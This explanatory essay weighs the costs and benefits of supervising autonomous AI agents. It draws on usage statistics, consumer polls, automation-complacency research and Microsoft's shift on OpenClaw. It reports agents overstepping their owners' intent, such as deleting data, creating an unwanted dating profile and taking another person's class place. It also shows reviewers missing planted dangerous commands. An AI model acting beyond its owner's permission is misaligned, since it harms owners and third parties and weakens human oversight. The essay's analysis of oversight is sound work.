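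The argument may be strongest for people who can't do the task themselves. Someone with poor sight may struggle with a long online form, and someone who finds paperwork overwhelming may never claim money they are owed. Without an agent, they might give a relative their password or leave the task undone. Asking them to review every command would give them another job they can't do. But they are badly placed to notice a mistake. First-hand accounts like Shahine's come from people who could have done the work themselves, so they are little help in judging how these users would fare.

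Too many prompts can also leave an owner with less oversight than a few would. Anthropic writes that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks altogether. Cursor's version of automatic review interrupts the user in only about 7 per cent of chats. That figure comes from the vendor and doesn't show how many bad actions got through, but it suggests that an agent can work with far fewer interruptions without dropping every check.

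### How much time agents save

Good measurements of the benefit are scarce. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, programmers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes than those who do not. This correlation does not show that auto mode causes the increase, because keen programmers may be more likely both to turn it on and to submit a lot of code. More changes are also not necessarily more useful work. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to assign the mode to some programmers at random and compare them with the rest.

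*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This drop is weak evidence that the staff chose convenience over oversight. Stepping in less often may have saved them time, but they may have done it because the agent was making fewer mistakes.

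*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compared how well two agents handled everyday errands: OpenClaw, running as installed, and Fo, which the researchers built themselves. OpenClaw completed 42 per cent of the errands and Fo 71 per cent. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools, such as a way to keep track of an unfinished task, and the researchers had an interest in Fo doing well. Still, an agent that completes fewer than half its errands saves time only if the owner can easily tell which ones it completed without relying on the agent's own reports.

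Checking takes time even when the AI only gives advice. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 54 per cent of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them. The owner also has to pay for the model. Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad* quotes Shahine as saying that the models that make these assistants good are expensive.

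### What experienced users do

In its autonomy study, published in February, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 per cent of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

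That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before every action, so newcomers started with close supervision whether they wanted it or not. People who disliked the product probably left long before their 750th session. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

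Users don't always interrupt an agent because they have spotted a danger. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, the user had received enough help. Interrupting also works only if the harm happens more slowly than the deletion at PocketOS did.

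The agent provides some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

The median Claude Code turn in the study lasted around 45 seconds. The study's most quoted figure, that Claude Code now works alone for over 45 minutes, applies to about one turn in a thousand.

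Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. That figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mistakenly labelled them as involving a person. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

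Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a week would do something irreversible about four times. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can test the result before releasing it, but the piano teacher can't test an email to a parent in the same way.

More recently, Anthropic reported in August that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Users who did this once didn't necessarily work unsupervised from then on, but the figures suggest that most people don't prefer manual approval. Future figures will reveal even less about how much users trust the agent, because auto mode is now the default on most paid plans and people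 who keep the default will work without most prompts.

### What people tell pollsters

The public as a whole sounds far more cautious, at least about money. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April how much they would let an AI agent spend without their final approval. 56 per cent would not let it shop for them at all, and another 24 per cent would insist on approving every purchase. In the Gartner survey of 322 US consumers that IT-Online reports, people were most willing to let AI make the decision for cheap goods such as household supplies, but even then only 11 per cent would do so. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* puts the share who would let an agent buy on its own at 6 per cent.

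But ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 69 per cent would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The marketing agency Croud commissioned the survey of more than 2,000 people and did not publish its margin of error, but sampling error couldn't explain a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that people had different tasks in mind when they answered. Someone may be happy for an AI to reorder washing powder and still refuse to let it "shop".

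The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and concluded that adoption was outpacing confidence. It found that 66 per cent worried about AI systems being hacked, while 16 per cent had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months. These figures do not show that people act inconsistently with their worries, because they add up to less than 100 per cent and it is possible that nobody was in both groups.

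The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* (2026) seems to show a sharper conflict, probably because many of its respondents were thinking of chatbots. Of 2,026 US adults asked in October, 68 per cent said they used an AI agent at least weekly, yet 50 per cent were uncomfortable with one using their card details. The first figure is hard to believe as a measure of agent use, because other surveys found lower figures for AI of any kind. In April, 48 per cent of YouGov's respondents used AI weekly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 37 per cent used it at least weekly for personal activities in November 2025. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe but doesn't share their card details is acting on their worry.

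In June, YouGov asked 1,126 US adults whether they would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight. Among daily AI users, 52 per cent said they definitely or probably would, compared with 8 per cent of people who never use AI. Using AI may build trust in it, or people who already trust AI may use it more, and a single poll can't separate these explanations.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) sorts remarks from people who have tried OpenClaw by what those people care about. One remark calls giving an agent system-level access "a security minefield", while another says that trust grows "once people see how consistently it performs", and a person could reasonably believe both.

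### Complacency and calibrated trust

Seeing an agent perform consistently can also make its owner worse at catching its failures, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for faults, and they also had to notice any faults the system missed.

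After about 20 minutes, volunteers doing three jobs at once were much worse at noticing an automated system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. People did well when watching for faults was their only task. This kind of complacency arises mostly because people shift their attention away from whatever seems to work without them. An owner who delegates email to an agent in order to do something else is in the same position as the volunteers with three jobs.

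In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, but the remedy isn't simply to trust machines less, because people with too little trust go without useful help. The piano teacher's trust would be well calibrated if she let her agent copy lesson times without checking but read every email it wrote to an angry parent.

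As with Claude Code's permission prompts, an owner's approval rate doesn't show whether they trust the agent the right amount. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about scientific work, where a record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the work carefully or approved it without checking.

Even users who put effort into checking an agent's work can miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The teacher could make the same kind of mistake by checking that the invoices add up without checking that the lessons took place.

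A detailed record of the agent's steps may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer. Verification was difficult partly because the agent's work had assumptions built into it, and partly because people's idea of a correct result was subjective and changed along the way.

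Employers can at least test their reviewers, much as Anthropic did with its planted commands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes such tests for people who approve an agent's actions in financial firms. To test herself, the teacher could ask a friend to occasionally put a false charge in her monthly table.

### A worked example

Whether supervising an agent is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm it prevents. Suppose an unsupervised agent saves its owner $100 worth of time a week and has a 0.5 per cent chance each week of causing a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.005 × $10,000, or $50 a week, so the agent leaves its owner $50 a week better off on average.

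More generally, if B is the weekly benefit, p the chance of a loss, L its size, e the share of losses that supervision prevents and C the cost of supervising, the weekly gain is

B − p(1 − e)L − C

If the expected loss is $50 a week and supervision takes $40 worth of the owner's time, supervision is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 80 per cent of the losses. If the owner prevented only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, supervision would save $6.80 a week and cost $40. Capping the possible loss at $500, for example with a prepaid account, works much better here because it reduces the expected loss to $2.50.

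| Arrangement | Expected weekly loss | Cost of supervision | Weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, no cap | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Supervision preventing 13.6% of losses | $43.20 | $40 | $16.80 |
| Supervision preventing 80% | $10.00 | $40 | $50.00 |
| Perfect supervision | $0 | $40 | $60.00 |
| Unsupervised, loss capped at $500 | $2.50 | $0 | $97.50 |

With these numbers, capping the agent works better than even perfect supervision. The cap also prevents the agent from doing some useful things, but it is worth having as long as the owner loses less than $47.50 a week in benefit.

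Supervision looks better if the owner reviews only the risky actions. An experiment on messaging agents, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), included one that sent ordinary messages by itself but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved them. If selective review cost the owner in the example $5 a week and prevented half the losses, it would save $25.

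### Where the sum fails

The 0.5 per cent weekly risk is the weakest number in the example, because nobody knows the figure for an untested agent and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent, the uncapped agent is worth nothing on average, and at 2 per cent it costs its owner an average of $100 a week.

Personal experience is a poor guide to risks this small. With a weekly risk of 11 per cent, an owner would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of going six months without a loss. To rule out a weekly risk above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 300 weeks without a loss, or nearly six years. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely with software that changes as fast as OpenClaw. An owner whose trust grows with each quiet week therefore has some evidence about common mistakes but very little about rare disasters.

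An agent that saves money on average can also cause a loss its owner can't afford. If the chance of a $10,000 loss is 0.5 per cent a week, the chance of at least one in a year is about 23 per cent, and making up for one would take 100 weeks of savings. A company with many agents could absorb that, but a piano teacher might not be able to.

Other losses can't sensibly be measured in money. Luo's unwanted dating profile cost him no money, and the leak of a private letter might not either. People who refuse such risks have not necessarily miscalculated.

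Users who consider only the harm to themselves will also supervise their agents too little, because agents can harm other people. If a teacher's agent copies 40 families' addresses to a stranger, she may lose a few pupils, but all 40 families lose their privacy. When one man's agent moved him up the waiting list for a gym class, somebody else lost a place.

Owners may supervise even less if they expect somebody else to pay. In its survey, SEON asked who should be responsible when an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Of the 885 people who gave an opinion, 65 per cent named the company behind the agent and 14 per cent named themselves, according to The Paypers. The law may assign responsibility differently, and a free agent may have no company behind it.

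### Microsoft's change of course

Organisations make the same trade-off, and Microsoft changed its position within three months. *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'* (Barry, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an investor audience that he found OpenClaw innovative but couldn't launch it, because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus". The company's security team advised treating OpenClaw as untrusted code and wrote that it was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation".

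Some of Microsoft's staff were already enthusiastic. Shahine had demonstrated Lobster to colleagues in February, and by 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft's office software. By 1 May, more than 3,000 employees a day were testing an OpenClaw-based desktop program, up from 100 the week before, GeekWire reported. Nadella was among the testers. In June, Microsoft announced Scout, an always-on assistant built on OpenClaw, and released it to selected business customers as an experimental preview.

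Zbyněk Sopuch of the data security firm Safetica told Barry that the reversal proved "competitive pressure will almost always win in the end". Competition probably did matter, since OpenAI and Nvidia were working with OpenClaw too. But Microsoft's Scout differs from the product Nadella had warned about. Microsoft says Scout uses only software packages that have been checked and signed, and that the company keeps the agent's credentials and rules outside the container it runs in. Each agent has its own identity, so administrators can see what it did and limit what it can reach. These measures address several objections to OpenClaw, though a model inside a well-built container can still misread a request.

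Jakob Werner, who helped build Scout, said the team also had to avoid restricting it so much that it could do nothing useful. Shahine told Runtime that users must approve every action that changes something, but Semafor reported that they can approve actions ahead of time. According to Microsoft's documentation for typed commands, Scout runs harmless commands, such as listing files, without asking. It pauses for approval before changing files or using the network, and it refuses destructive commands.

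Some of the company's staff also wanted people to depend on Scout daily. In internal plans obtained by the news site 404 Media, they called the first phase of the launch "Make people addicted". One employee called the wording "very troubling", while another thought most large technology companies wanted the same thing without admitting it. Users who depend on an assistant may find it harder to withdraw its access after it makes a mistake.
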